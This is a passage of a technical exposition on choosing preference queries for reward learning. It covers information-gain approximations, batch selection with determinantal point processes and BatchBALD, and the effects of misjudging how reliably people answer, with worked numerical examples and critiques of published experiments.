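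Now take two questions with feature differences of length 1, a prior with variance 1 in every direction, and noise of variance 1. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the feature differences, then

$$I+K=\begin{pmatrix}2&c\\c&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det(I+K)=4-c^2$$

One question alone gives half a bit. The table shows the total for two, and what happens when the noise is much lower.

| Second question | Information, $\sigma^2=1$ | Information, $\sigma^2=0.01$ |
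|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 bits | 3.33 bits |
| At right angles to the first | 1.00 bits | 6.66 bits |
| Cosine 0.9 with the first | 0.84 bits | 5.52 bits |
| Same as the first | 0.79 bits | 3.83 bits |

With a lot of noise, repeating a question adds more than half as much information as asking an unrelated one, because the repeat helps average out the error. With little noise, the repeat adds only 0.5 bits, compared with 3.33 for the unrelated question. The value of variety therefore depends on how reliable the answers are. A cosine of −0.9 gives the same result as 0.9, since swapping A and B only changes the sign of the answer.

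The Gaussian formula scores a whole set of comparisons without using the possible answers. For 20 comparisons, it requires the determinant of a 20 by 20 matrix, while exact information gain requires a sum over 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers. Determinantal point processes use determinants like this one to assign probabilities to subsets.

### Logistic answers and few data

When a person picks A or B instead of reporting a number with Gaussian noise, the usual adaptation replaces $1/\sigma^2$ for each question with $p(1-p)$. A comparison is then equivalent to a measurement with noise variance 4 at $p=0.5$ and 21 at $p=0.95$. This adaptation uses the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights. As Shen and colleagues explain, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem justifies this approximation in the limit of many answers. The theorem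 does not guarantee that the approximation is accurate after only ten or twenty answers, which is all that some users will give.

The formula's error depends on the uncertainty about $w\cdot\psi$. Suppose $w\cdot\psi$ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0, so that $p$ is 0.5 at the mean.

| Prior variance of $w\cdot\psi$ | Determinant formula | Exact information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.14 bits |
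| 9 | 0.85 bits | 0.48 bits |
| 100 | 2.35 bits | 0.81 bits |

The last value in the middle column is impossible because it exceeds the 1-bit limit for a pairwise answer. The formula is fairly accurate when the program is already close to the right weights, but it greatly overestimates the information from bold questions at the start.

A second difficulty is that $p$ depends on $w$, which the program is trying to learn. With numerical answers and constant noise, $F$ is the same for every $w$, but with comparisons the program has to plug in an estimate of $w$. Huan and colleagues call this "local" design and describe it as relatively crude, because it ignores uncertainty about the estimate and the resulting design may depend sharply on that estimate.

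In the one-feature case, suppose the program stretches the feature difference until its estimate of $x$ is 2.4. If the true weight is three times the estimate, the true $x$ is 7.2, and the comparison gives 9 percent as much information as the best one would. The program would then need about 11 times as many such answers for the same precision. If the true weight is a third of the estimate, the comparison gives 31 percent as much information, and the program would need about three times as many answers. Overestimating how hard a question is therefore loses more information than underestimating it, at least for errors of this size.

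One remedy is to ask a few questions, estimate $w$ again and plan the next few. Another is to plan for the worst plausible $w$, which usually makes the optimisation hard. The most common remedy is to average $\log\det(\Sigma^{-1}+F)$ over the prior. Huan and colleagues regard that average as an approximation too, because $\Sigma^{-1}+F$ can be very far from the inverse covariance of the actual posterior.

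The running example lets us test both plug-in and averaging against exact values. Its four candidate weight vectors have mean (0, 0, 1), and their covariance matrix is the identity. All numbers are in bits.

| Questions asked | Exact information gain | Determinant, $p$ at the mean weights | Determinant, averaged over the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 0.714 | 0.832 | 0.249 |
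| Question 4 | 0.562 | 0.495 | 0.194 |
| Questions 2 and 3 | 1.427 | 1.663 | 0.498 |
| Questions 2 and 4 | 1.114 | 1.240 | 0.426 |
| Question 2 twice | 0.880 | 1.208 | 0.433 |

For single questions, both approximations rank the questions correctly and rightly give question 1 a score of zero. Using the mean weights also ranks the three pairs correctly, though partly by luck. The mean is not one of the four candidates, and it implies that the person is undecided about question 2, whereas each candidate predicts the answer with 95 percent confidence.

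Averaging over the candidates ranks asking question 2 twice above asking questions 2 and 4, because Fisher information measures how well an answer separates a weight vector from its close neighbours. At each candidate, the answer to question 2 is nearly certain and a small change in the weights would hardly alter it, so the answer counts as a very noisy measurement, worth repeating, under the formula. But the four candidates are far apart, and a single answer already separates them well.

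This problem becomes less serious after many answers, because only weight vectors close to one another remain plausible. For reward models built on deep networks, Liu and colleagues caution that the quality of such local approximations "has not been fully studied".

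## Determinantal point processes and the choice of a batch

Before each new query, the program has to sample the posterior again and score the whole pool while the person waits. It can avoid most of these waits by choosing a batch, a set of queries selected together before receiving any of the answers. Biyik and colleagues point out that batches also let several people with similar preferences answer different queries at the same time, and that a reward model that is slow to fit needs refitting only once per batch. But the program has to estimate how much the queries overlap without knowing the answers.

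### Why the best single queries make a poor batch

In the running example, questions 2 and 3 have the highest information gain, 0.714 bits each. Together they yield the full sum, 1.427 bits, because they separate the candidates in different ways. The scores of questions 2 and 4 add up to 1.276 bits, but the pair yields only 1.114 bits. Asking question 2 twice yields 0.880 bits.

A pool of 500,000 queries will usually contain many near copies of its best query. Suppose question 2 had nine copies that all scored very slightly above question 3. The ten highest-scoring queries would then be question 2 and its nine copies. Their scores add up to 7.14 bits, but their answers can provide at most 1 bit, because they only show whether the right reward function is in the pair $w_1$ and $w_2$ or the pair $w_3$ and $w_4$. Five copies of question 2 and five of question 3 would yield 1.99 of the 2 bits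 available.

Even the best batch can yield less information than the same number of queries asked one at a time, because the earlier answers can't be used to choose the later queries. With two features and an error-free person, ten successive queries can yield 10 bits, narrowing the direction of $w$ to about a third of a degree. A batch of ten amounts to ten lines through the origin, which at best cut the circle into 20 sectors of 18 degrees, or 4.3 bits. The loss gets smaller with more features because the planes can divide the space into more regions, so a batch of ten can yield up to 8.0 bits with four features and 9.6 with six.

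Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and increasing their size later, because the first answers are the most informative, though they keep the batch size fixed throughout each run in their own experiments.

### Joint information gain

The right score for a batch is the information that all its answers provide together:

$$I(w;a_1,\dots,a_k) \;=\; H(a_1,\dots,a_k)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_w\,H(a_i\mid w)$$

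The second term is a plain sum, so only the first term reflects overlap between queries. Answers to nearly identical queries help predict one another, so their joint entropy is smaller than the sum of their separate entropies.

Finding the batch with the highest score is the hard part. Even if the program first narrows the pool to 200 queries, there are about $2.25\times10^{16}$ possible batches of ten. At a million batches per second, checking them all would take around 700 years.

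A greedy algorithm starts with the best single query and then repeatedly adds the query that most increases the joint information gain. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal introduced this procedure for classifiers in 2019 under the name BatchBALD. A batch is a fixed list, so the simple guarantee for submodular functions applies, rather than the more complicated one for adaptive plans. With exact scores, a greedy batch of ten yields at least 65 percent of the information in the best batch of that size.

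The amount of computation doubles with each query added to the batch, because $H(a_1,\dots,a_k)$ is a sum over $2^k$ patterns of answers. Picking ten out of 200 queries with 1,000 posterior samples takes about 400 million multiplications, which is manageable, since scoring the whole pool already takes 500 million evaluations of the logistic curve. Picking twenty takes about 400 billion multiplications, so BatchBALD randomly samples answer patterns for larger batches.

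The estimate also needs more posterior samples for a batch than for a single query. With 1,000 samples, it can be up to about 0.7 bits too low for a batch of ten. The shortfall is largest for batches whose answers depend strongly on $w$, which are the batches the program is meant to find.

### Spreading a batch out by distance

In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh avoided the joint calculation. They scored queries one by one with volume removal, kept the best 200, and compared four ways of choosing a batch from them. Three of the four use the distance between feature differences $\psi$ to measure how much two queries differ.

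- Greedy selection takes the $k$ queries with the highest single scores. Unlike BatchBALD, it ignores overlap completely.
- Medoid selection sorts the 200 queries into $k$ clusters and takes the medoid of each, which is the member with the smallest average distance to the others. The average of a cluster would not do, because there may be no two trajectories that produce it.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but only with queries on the outer boundary (the convex hull) of the set.
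- Successive elimination finds the two queries that are closest together, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until $k$ are left.

Suppose four queries lie along a line at positions 0, 0.1, 1 and 3, with scores 0.70, 0.71, 0.60 and 0.65, and the program must select two. Successive elimination discards the query at 0 and then the one at 1, leaving the queries at 0.1 and 3, which are far apart and have good scores. Medoid selection uses the scores only to pick the initial 200 queries.

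Choosing boundary medoids usually avoids the queries with near-identical options that volume removal overrates, an advantage that has little to do with variety. These queries have a $\psi$ close to zero. Since every $\psi$ has a counterpart in the opposite direction, they tend to lie in the middle of the set, and the method looks only at the boundary.

Bıyık and Sadigh also extend the volume removal guarantee to greedy selection and successive elimination. Both methods always keep the best single query, because elimination removes a query only when a better one is nearby. Their proof counts only the volume that this query removes, so the bound is very weak. With batches of ten, removing 95 percent of the volume that the best adaptive strategy removes could take 30 times as many queries.

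### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a probability distribution over subsets of a collection. It starts from a kernel $L$, which is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column for each query. The probability of a subset $A$ is

$$P(A)\;\propto\;\det L_A$$

where $L_A$ contains only the rows and columns of the queries in $A$. The kernel has to be positive semidefinite, meaning that its entries are the inner products of some set of arrows. The determinant is then the squared volume that the arrows span, so it is never negative. A DPP can produce subsets of any size. Calandriello, Dereziński and Valko, in *Sampling from a k-DPP without looking at all items*, use the version that a fixed batch size requires, a k-DPP, which allows only subsets with exactly $k$ items.

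For two queries, the determinant is $L_{11}L_{22}-L_{12}^2$. To see what this rewards, write each entry of the kernel as $L_{ij}=q_iS_{ij}q_j$, where $q_i$ is a score for query $i$ and $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between queries $i$ and $j$, with $S_{ii}=1$. Then

$$\det L_{\{1,2\}} = q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-S_{12}^2), \qquad \det L_A=\Big(\prod_{i\in A}q_i^2\Big)\det S_A$$

A batch is therefore probable if its queries have high scores and are unlike one another.

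For the running example, let $q$ be the information gain of each question and let $S$ be the cosine of the angle between feature differences. The feature differences of questions 2 and 3 are at right angles, and each has a cosine of 0.577 with that of question 4. The determinant is 0.259 for questions 2 and 3, and 0.107 for question 4 paired with either of them. Question 1 has a score of zero, so no batch contains it. A k-DPP with $k=2$ therefore picks questions 2 and 3 with probability 55 percent, and each of the other two pairs with probability just under 23 percent.

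With three or more queries, a determinant can detect overlap that pairwise comparisons miss. For example, three queries might be represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, pointing at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Every pair has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5, but the determinant is 0 because the queries give no information about the direction out of the plane. Three arrows that don't lie in one plane can have a cosine of 0.5 for every pair and a determinant of 0.5. A method that checks only the size of each pair's cosine, ignoring its sign, can't tell these two batches apart.

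Two exponents set the balance between scores and variety. Biyik and colleagues raise the determinant to a power $\alpha$ and use $q_i^{\gamma/\alpha}$ in place of $q_i$, which gives

$$P(A)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_{i\in A}q_i^{2\gamma}\Big)\,(\det S_A)^{\alpha}$$

Raising $\alpha$ puts more weight on variety, and raising $\gamma$ more on the scores. Suppose queries X and Y both score 0.7 and have a similarity of 0.9, while query Z scores 0.5 and has a similarity of 0 to X. With $\alpha=\gamma=1$, the pair X and Z is 2.7 times as probable as X and Y. Raising $\gamma$ to 3 makes X and Y the more probable pair. The formula is only a proxy for joint information gain, so the theory doesn't determine the right values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.

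### From a pool to a batch

The 2024 algorithm goes through these steps for every batch:

1. Draw 1,000 samples of $w$ from the posterior.
2. Compute the information gain of all 500,000 queries in the pool and keep the best 200.
3. Build the kernel for those 200, using information gain as the score.
4. Search for the most probable batch of ten under the DPP.
5. Ask the person all ten queries and update the posterior with the answers.

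Step 2 filters the pool for speed. A kernel for the whole pool would have 250 billion entries, whereas a kernel for 200 queries has 40,000. The filter can also defeat the purpose of the method, because the best 200 of 500,000 queries may all be near copies of one another. This is a real risk with two features. Once there is a rough estimate of $w$, the most informative queries are mostly those with $\psi$ perpendicular to it, and in a plane these vectors all lie on a single line. With four features, the perpendicular directions fill a three-dimensional space, so the selected queries have more room to differ.

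The similarity in step 3 is a Gaussian function of distance:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The similarity equals 1 for identical feature differences and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ determines what counts as close. Biyik and colleagues set it to the expected distance between the two nearest of $k$ random points in a unit cube with one dimension per feature. This rule of thumb does not depend on how the actual queries are distributed. If $\sigma$ is far too small, all queries count as dissimilar and the DPP selects the ten with the best scores.

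They also set $\gamma$ to 1. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, which presents an earlier version of the method with volume removal scores, the same group tuned $\gamma$ separately for four tasks and chose 0, 1, 1 and 4. Changing $\gamma$ affected learning so little that they found it hard to pick a best value. The filter probably explains this, since almost all the queries it keeps have volume removal scores very close to 0.5, and nearly equal scores make little difference whatever their exponent.

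The choice of $\gamma$ does matter for the theoretical guarantee, though. The earlier paper claims the same batch guarantee as successive elimination, arguing that the greedy search always starts with the best-scoring query. With $\gamma=0$, the value it used for the driving task, the search treats all queries as equally good and can start with any of them.

#### Finding the most probable batch

A program could draw a batch at random from the DPP or look for the most probable batch, called the mode. Calandriello and colleagues note that existing k-DPP samplers go through the whole collection several times before they draw anything. Finding the mode exactly is NP-hard, and even guaranteeing a determinant within a factor of $2^{ck}$ of the largest is hard, for some constant $c>0$.

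Biyik and colleagues nevertheless look for the mode, because an approximate search for it is faster than sampling. At each step, their greedy search adds the query that gives the largest determinant together with those already in the batch. Even the first choice can rule out the best batch. If three queries with equal scores lie in a row, a search for a batch of two that starts with the middle one can't choose the two at the ends, which make the most varied pair. In the worst case, the greedy determinant for a batch of $k$ queries is smaller than the maximum by a factor of $k^{O(k)}$, which is ten billion for ten queries if the hidden constant is 1.

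A second method, maximum coordinate rounding, has a better guarantee. It first solves an easier problem, in which the batch may contain fractions of queries that add up to $k$. It then puts the query with the largest fraction into the batch, adjusts the kernel for that choice, and solves the problem again for the remaining $k-1$ places. Each choice reduces the determinant by at most a factor of $e$, so the final determinant is within a factor of $e^k$ of the largest possible, which is about 22,000 for a batch of ten.

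Biyik and colleagues compared rounding with greedy search on 200 random points in a square, with 100 runs for each batch size $k$. Rounding found a determinant at least as large as the greedy one in 93 percent of runs with $k=3$ and 97 percent with $k=20$. They kept greedy search for their learning experiments because rounding takes much longer for large batches. They don't report whether the larger determinants would have sped up learning.

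Searching for the mode also makes one of the two exponents redundant, because raising every determinant to the same power does not change which is largest. Only the ratio $\gamma/\alpha$ matters.

### Where the kernel goes wrong

Swapping a question's two options turns $\psi$ into $-\psi$ but leaves the question the same. A kernel based on distance gives the two versions a very low similarity because they lie on opposite sides of the origin. The table shows the effect in the running example, with $\sigma$ equal to the length of question 2's feature difference.

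| Batch | Joint information gain | Determinant, cosine kernel | Determinant, Gaussian kernel | Determinant, corrected Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions 2 and 3 | 1.427 bits | 0.259 | 0.224 | 0.150 |
| Questions 2 and 4 | 1.114 bits | 0.107 | 0.085 | 0.058 |
| Question 2 twice | 0.880 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 2 and its swapped version | 0.880 bits | 0 | 0.255 | 0 |

The Gaussian kernel ranks the swapped repeat first for any $\sigma$. A random pool is unlikely to contain an exact reversal of its best query, but it is as likely to contain a near reversal as a near copy. In a bad case, half the batch could repeat the other half. Biyik and colleagues describe no step that prevents this, although their public code could contain one. Medoid selection and successive elimination have the same weakness because they also use distances between feature differences. Similarly, $\psi$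 and $3\psi$ are far apart, although an error-free person always gives both the same answer.

The last column of the table shows one possible correction, which adds the similarities to $\psi_j$ and $-\psi_j$, then rescales the result so that each query has similarity 1 with itself. The determinants then rank questions 2 and 3 first and both kinds of repeat last. Dividing every $\psi$ by its length beforehand would solve the problem with $3\psi$ and lose little, because the length already affects the score $q$.

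A cosine or inner-product kernel has neither problem, but its determinant is zero for any batch with more queries than features. Five vectors in a four-dimensional space, for example, can't span a five-dimensional volume. The driving simulator has four features and the batches contain ten queries, so a greedy search with such a kernel would choose four queries sensibly but have no basis for choosing the other six, since every possible addition would give a determinant of zero.

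Both kinds of kernel give a repeated query no value, even though repeating a question helps average out a person's errors. Asking question 2 a second time adds 0.167 bits, while a very short version of question 3, with $w\cdot\psi$ at 0.1 or −0.1, adds only 0.0018 bits. Under the cosine kernel, a DPP always ranks this version of question 3 above the repeat, because the repeat makes the determinant zero. In practice, the filter will usually have removed queries as poor as this one.

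The determinant of $I+K/\sigma^2$, from the Gaussian model of the previous section, avoids most of these difficulties. It uses inner products, so swapping the options in a question does not change it, and the added identity matrix keeps it positive for batches of any size, even when questions repeat. Although it overestimates bold questions early on, it would have been a natural method to include in the experiments.

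Choosing a batch is also hard when people may skip questions. *Reliability-Aware Determinantal Point Processes for Robust Informative Data Selection in Large Language Models* (Sarlak and Razi, 2026) studies missing items in training data and prompts rather than in preference data. If a selected item fails to arrive, its row and column in the kernel become zeros, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The expected logarithm is therefore minus infinity for any batch containing an item that might not arrive, however small the risk.

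Sarlak and Razi fix this by giving a missing item a small weight $\varepsilon$ instead of zero. The expected value then splits into the usual log-determinant and a penalty for each unreliable item. This fix would be awkward for preference queries because the size of the penalty depends on the arbitrary $\varepsilon$, and a near copy adds no value as a backup for a query that the person may skip. The determinant of $I+K/\sigma^2$ doesn't need the fix, because a skipped query multiplies it by 1.

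### The simulations

Biyik and colleagues tested the batch methods on five simulated tasks. For each task, they drew 100 random reward functions and simulated a person who answered every query without error. The program asked six batches of ten queries on four of the tasks and nine batches on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad.

| Task | Features | Best batch method | Seconds per query, one at a time |
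|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch robot arm | 4 | DPP | too slow to run |
| Driving | 4 | DPP | 36 |
| Tossing | 4 | DPP | 46 |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | successive elimination | 69 |
| Swimming robot | 3 | DPP | 146 |

Methods were scored by the area under the alignment curve, which rewards learning both early and well. The DPP beat every other batch method in four of the tasks (p < 0.005). The paper does not explain why Lunar Lander was the exception. Lunar Lander has the most features, and the rule for $\sigma$ may suit it badly, but this is a guess. Overall, successive elimination came second, followed by simulated annealing, boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. Greedy selection's last place fits the point about near copies, since it is the only one of these methods that does nothing to reduce overlap.

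It is surprising that simulated annealing came only third, because it searched directly for the batch with the highest joint information gain, while the methods that beat it only approximate that quantity. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a batch and gradually stops accepting changes for the worse. Biyik and colleagues stopped it after the time that the slowest of their own methods needed, which may have been far too early with $10^{16}$ possible batches.

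The simulated people also never made errors, although the program assumed that they did. Under that assumption, repeating a question can increase the joint information gain, but an error-free person's second answer adds nothing. The DPP assigns no value to repeats, so the error-free setting favors it. The comparison also leaves out BatchBALD, which selects questions greedily by joint information gain and would have been computationally feasible for batches of ten. The results therefore support the DPP over the clustering methods, but they don't show that it is better than BatchBALD.

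The 2019 preprint had already reported nearly the same ranking with volume removal as the score. On four tasks with pools of 100,000 queries, the DPP outperformed every older batch method after 30 answers (p < 0.05), except that successive elimination matched it on a linear dynamical system. The simulated people in these experiments also made no errors.

Only the 2018 study includes people who make mistakes. In one of its tasks, the features were the control inputs, and simulated people answered according to the logistic model. Successive elimination had the best average of the batch methods and was significantly better than medoids and greedy selection (p < 0.05), but its lead over boundary medoids was less certain. Bıyık and Sadigh measured each of the ten runs at nine points and counted every measurement separately, so the p-values are probably too small.

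That task is also the fairest test of how much choosing queries in batches slows learning. Learning was faster when queries were chosen one at a time than with any batch method, as the argument about planes and sectors suggests it should be. Optimisation was easy in that task because the optimiser could set the features directly.

### How much time a batch saves

In the 2024 experiments, the batch methods took about 3 to 4 seconds per query, while choosing one query at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds. Much of this 11- to 50-fold difference arises because the batch methods pick from a pool that exists before learning starts, whereas the one-at-a-time method builds every query from scratch. The one-at-a-time method was too slow to use with the Fetch arm. On Lunar Lander and the tossing task, it also found poor queries, so its slow learning there is not evidence in favour of batches.

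A fairer baseline would choose one query at a time, scoring the same pool before each query. The batch methods take 3 to 4 seconds per query, or 30 to 40 seconds for a batch of ten, and choosing a single query from the pool should take no longer than choosing a whole batch. Batching alone therefore makes each query at most about ten times faster to choose. Scoring time is also proportional to the size of the pool, so a program that asks one query at a time could cut its pool to 50,000 and spend roughly as much time scoring per query as the batch methods do, although it would still have to sample the posterior before each query.

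Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison may be biased in this way. They reply that repeated sampling would still make the one-at-a-time method slow, and that this method would outperform the DPP per query if it used the pool. The better choice then depends on whether computing time or the person's patience is the tighter limit. Some people may also prefer batches because they would rather wait half a minute once than three seconds ten times.

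### Real people and batches

The user study in the 2024 paper is the one from 2018, which did not test the DPP. Ten people answered 150 queries for each of two tasks, driving and tossing. The researchers used successive elimination to choose the queries in batches of ten, with volume removal as the score. They tested no other method, so the study shows that batches can work with real people but not how well they work compared with other methods. The researchers judged that the learned driving was safe and sensible after 70 queries and that 100 were enough for tossing.

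The answers were less tidy than those of a simulated person. Most participants wanted similar driving, but one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another regarded some of the collisions as near misses. After 150 answers, the posterior was still wider for these two than for the rest. In the tossing task, some people were unsure how to compare throws in which the object fell between the two baskets, and the program was also less certain about their weights.

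## Errors in the model of the person's answers

The logistic model describes random errors, which do not include a participant seeing a collision as a near miss. Information gain, volume removal and D-optimal design all score questions with the choice model, and the program uses the same model in Bayes' rule to interpret the answers. An error in the model can therefore lead the program to ask a worse question and to give the answer too much or too little weight.

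### Assuming the wrong reliability

The rationality coefficient sets how consistent the program assumes the person to be, which affects the choice of question. In the running example, question 2 splits the four reward functions evenly. A version of question 4 with a feature difference a third longer separates only $w_4$ from the rest, but its options differ more than those of question 2.

| Assumed coefficient | Chance of the better option, question 2 | Chance of the better option, longer question 4 | Information gain, question 2 | Information gain, longer question 4 |
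|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.714 bits | 0.689 bits |
| 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.119 bits | 0.150 bits |

With a consistent person the even split is worth more. With an erratic person the larger difference matters more, and the ranking reverses.

The program loses little information by picking the wrong one of these two questions. If it assumes a coefficient of 1 and the person's is 0.29, it asks question 2 and loses a fifth of the information it could have gained. If it assumes 0.29 and the person's is 1, it loses 4 percent.

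Misinterpreting the answers does more harm. Suppose the program assumes that the person answers questions 2 and 3 with 95 percent reliability, but the true figure is 70 percent. After one answer to each, the program assigns a probability of 90 percent to the reward function it considers most likely, although that function is the right one only 49 percent of the time. The program also stops repeating questions too soon. If the person gives the same answer to question 2 twice, the program assigns a probability of 99.7 percent to one pair of reward functions containing the true one, and calculates that asking a third time would yield only 0.01 bits of information. With the correct reliability, these figures would be 84 percent and 0.06 bits.

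If the program assumes the person is less consistent than they are, it mostly wastes questions. For example, if the person is right 95 percent of the time and the program assumes 70 percent, it needs four agreeing answers to reach the confidence that one answer would justify. Its conclusions are too cautious, but more answers will correct this.

The length of $w$ gives some protection against the more dangerous error, which is to overestimate how consistently the person answers. When the prior covers all weights of length up to 1, the posterior can move towards short weights, which describe erratic people. It cannot represent anyone more consistent than a weight vector of length 1 describes. In their main simulations, Bıyık and colleagues drew every true weight vector with length exactly 1, so their simulated people were as consistent as the model permits.

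*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested the coefficient's two uses separately: choosing which type of feedback to request, such as demonstrations or comparisons, and interpreting the feedback. In one setting, the program needed the correct coefficient for choosing, because otherwise it did not ask for comparisons. Using the correct coefficient for interpretation mattered more when the assumed coefficient was too high for every type of feedback than when it was too low. This fits the asymmetry in the example.

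*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports a more reassuring simulation. Its method uses the Fisher information matrix to choose both a conversation and the teacher who will judge it. Performance remained stable when the researchers added a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each teacher's rationality parameter. However, they used the altered values only in the matrix for choosing, and they tested only overestimates. The result agrees with the example, where errors in choosing questions caused small losses, but it does not test the larger harm from misreading answers.

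### Errors of a different kind

A single coefficient can't describe every way people are inconsistent. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes noise in the response from noise in the preference itself, where the person's weights vary randomly around a stable average. In its simulations, a Bayesian method for choosing questions did best under response noise but did not bring a similar improvement in every setting with preference noise. When the noise faded over time, choosing questions actively helped much more under response noise, but under preference noise it still helped only if the noise was fairly small.

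A likely reason is that preference noise removes the advantage of large differences. Under the logistic model, doubling $\psi$ makes errors rarer. If the weights themselves vary randomly, doubling $\psi$ doubles both the reward difference and the effect of that variation, so the person errs just as often. A program that chooses comparisons with a large $\psi$ therefore won't get the more reliable answers that the logistic model predicts.

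When the model has the wrong form, what the program learns also depends on which questions it asks. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) studies this with choices between gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10 against no change. The simulated person follows prospect theory, in which people can weigh losses and probabilities unevenly, while the program's model allows only for expected utility. The paper's hypothesis is that assuming choices are noisier than they really are will reduce the bias. This is plausible because answers that don't fit the model shift the program's estimates less when the assumed noise is higher.

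### One wrong answer can be enough

The most extreme assumption about reliability is that people never err, so each answer permanently eliminates candidate reward functions (a hard cut). If the person answers 5 percent of questions wrongly, the true reward function has a 60 percent chance of remaining after ten cuts and a 21 percent chance after thirty.

Suppose the true function is $w_1$ and the person answers question 2 wrongly. A hard cut leaves only $w_3$ and $w_4$. A correct answer to question 3 then leaves only $w_3$, so the program assigns probability 1 to the wrong function. If it asked question 2 again and got the correct answer, no candidates would remain.

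With soft updates at 95 percent reliability, the wrong answer lowers the probability of $w_1$ from 0.25 to 0.025. A correct answer to the same question brings it back to 0.25, and another raises it to 0.475. The learner needs extra questions to recover from the mistake, but it can always recover.

Soft updates can still be nearly as drastic as hard cuts. Under the logistic model, if the true function favours A by 6 and a rival favours B by 6, one mistaken answer of B multiplies the rival's odds by about 400. A simple protection is to assume that the person presses the wrong button with some fixed probability $\varepsilon$, however clear the choice:

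$$P(\text{A}\mid w)=\varepsilon+\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1+\exp(-w\cdot\psi)}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, no single answer can change the odds between two reward functions by more than a factor of 9.

### Cutting by vote

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, keep the hard cuts but make them less strict. Their program asks a batch of $N$ questions and keeps every candidate reward function that agrees with at least $\lfloor(1-\gamma)N\rfloor$ of the answers, where $\gamma$ is the largest share of false answers allowed. With $N=10$ and $\gamma=0.2$, a candidate is kept if it agrees with at least eight answers. The true reward function is then never removed, provided that no batch contains more than two false answers.

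The candidates are 16 neural networks, so the method isn't restricted to linear rewards. The program picks questions by counting how many networks prefer each option and requiring at least five on each side. This score is proportional to volume removal for a person who never errs, and computing it requires no assumption about how reliable the answers are.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks, with a simulated person whose answers they flipped at random. The baseline fitted three networks with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The table gives the true reward the robot collected in three of the tasks, averaged over five runs.

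| Task | Planning with the true reward | Baseline, no false answers | Vote-based cuts, no false answers | Baseline, 30% false | Vote-based cuts, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

The methods performed similarly on two of the three tasks when all answers were true, but the vote-based cuts performed much better on all three when 30 percent were false. They also did better with false answers on two tasks with a robot hand and one with a four-legged robot. In a separate test on the walking task with 20 percent false answers, setting $\gamma$ to 0 made performance much worse, while setting it to 0.3 made little difference. Setting $\gamma$ too high seems safer than setting it too low, though Xie and colleagues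 expect a high value to require more questions because each batch eliminates less.

The main tests set $\gamma$ to the actual error rate, which nobody would know for a real person. Even knowing the rate would not secure the guarantee. If a person errs independently on 20 percent of questions, 32 percent of batches of ten will contain more than the two false answers that $\gamma=0.2$ allows, and each such batch can permanently eliminate the true function. With $\gamma=0.3$, 12 percent of batches still exceed the limit. The walking task used 80 batches without errors and 120 with 20 percent errors, so the guarantee would almost certainly fail at some point for such a person. Those runs also required 800 and 1,200 answers, far more than most people would give.

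The random flips suit the method's assumptions better than the baseline's. False answers were as likely on obvious comparisons as on close ones, and under the plain Bradley-Terry model those on obvious comparisons distort the estimate most. The baseline had no term like the $\varepsilon$ above to allow for such errors, so the experiment does not show that voting beats a soft update with a better choice model.

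### Letting people say "about equal"

Some wrong answers occur only because the person has to choose. Bıyık and colleagues therefore added a third answer, "about equal", with a minimum perceivable difference $\delta$. The probabilities become

$$P(\text{A}\mid w)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\delta-w\cdot\psi)}\qquad P(\text{B}\mid w)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\delta+w\cdot\psi)}$$

$$P(\text{about equal}\mid w)=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(\text{A}\mid w)\,P(\text{B}\mid w)$$

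At $\delta=0$ the third answer has probability 0, and the formulas reduce to the logistic model. At $\delta=1$, a person comparing two identical options says "about equal" 46 percent of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

For question 2, with $w\cdot\psi=2.94$, the probability of the right answer falls from 95 to 87.5 percent, that of the wrong answer falls from 5 to 1.9 percent, and the new "about equal" option takes the remaining 10.6 percent. Under the formulas, this option therefore absorbs 62 percent of the wrong answers but only 8 percent of the right ones. The scores change as follows.

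| | Volume removal, two answers | Volume removal, three answers | Information gain, two answers | Information gain, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.5 | 0.642 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.589 | 0.714 | 0.761 |
| Question 4 | 0.399 | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.607 |

Information gain rises slightly, and its ranking of the questions stays the same. For volume removal, the third answer breaks the tie between questions 1 and 2, but wrongly puts the question with near-identical options first.

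Bıyık and colleagues state that the "About equal" option prevents identical trajectories from being a global optimum of volume removal. This is true for $\delta=1$, the value they used, but false for every $\delta$ up to $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). Volume removal is largest when all three answers are equally likely. "About equal" is most likely when the trajectories are identical, but for $\delta$ below $\ln 2$ its probability is still less than a third. Identical trajectories therefore come as close to an even three-way split as any question can.

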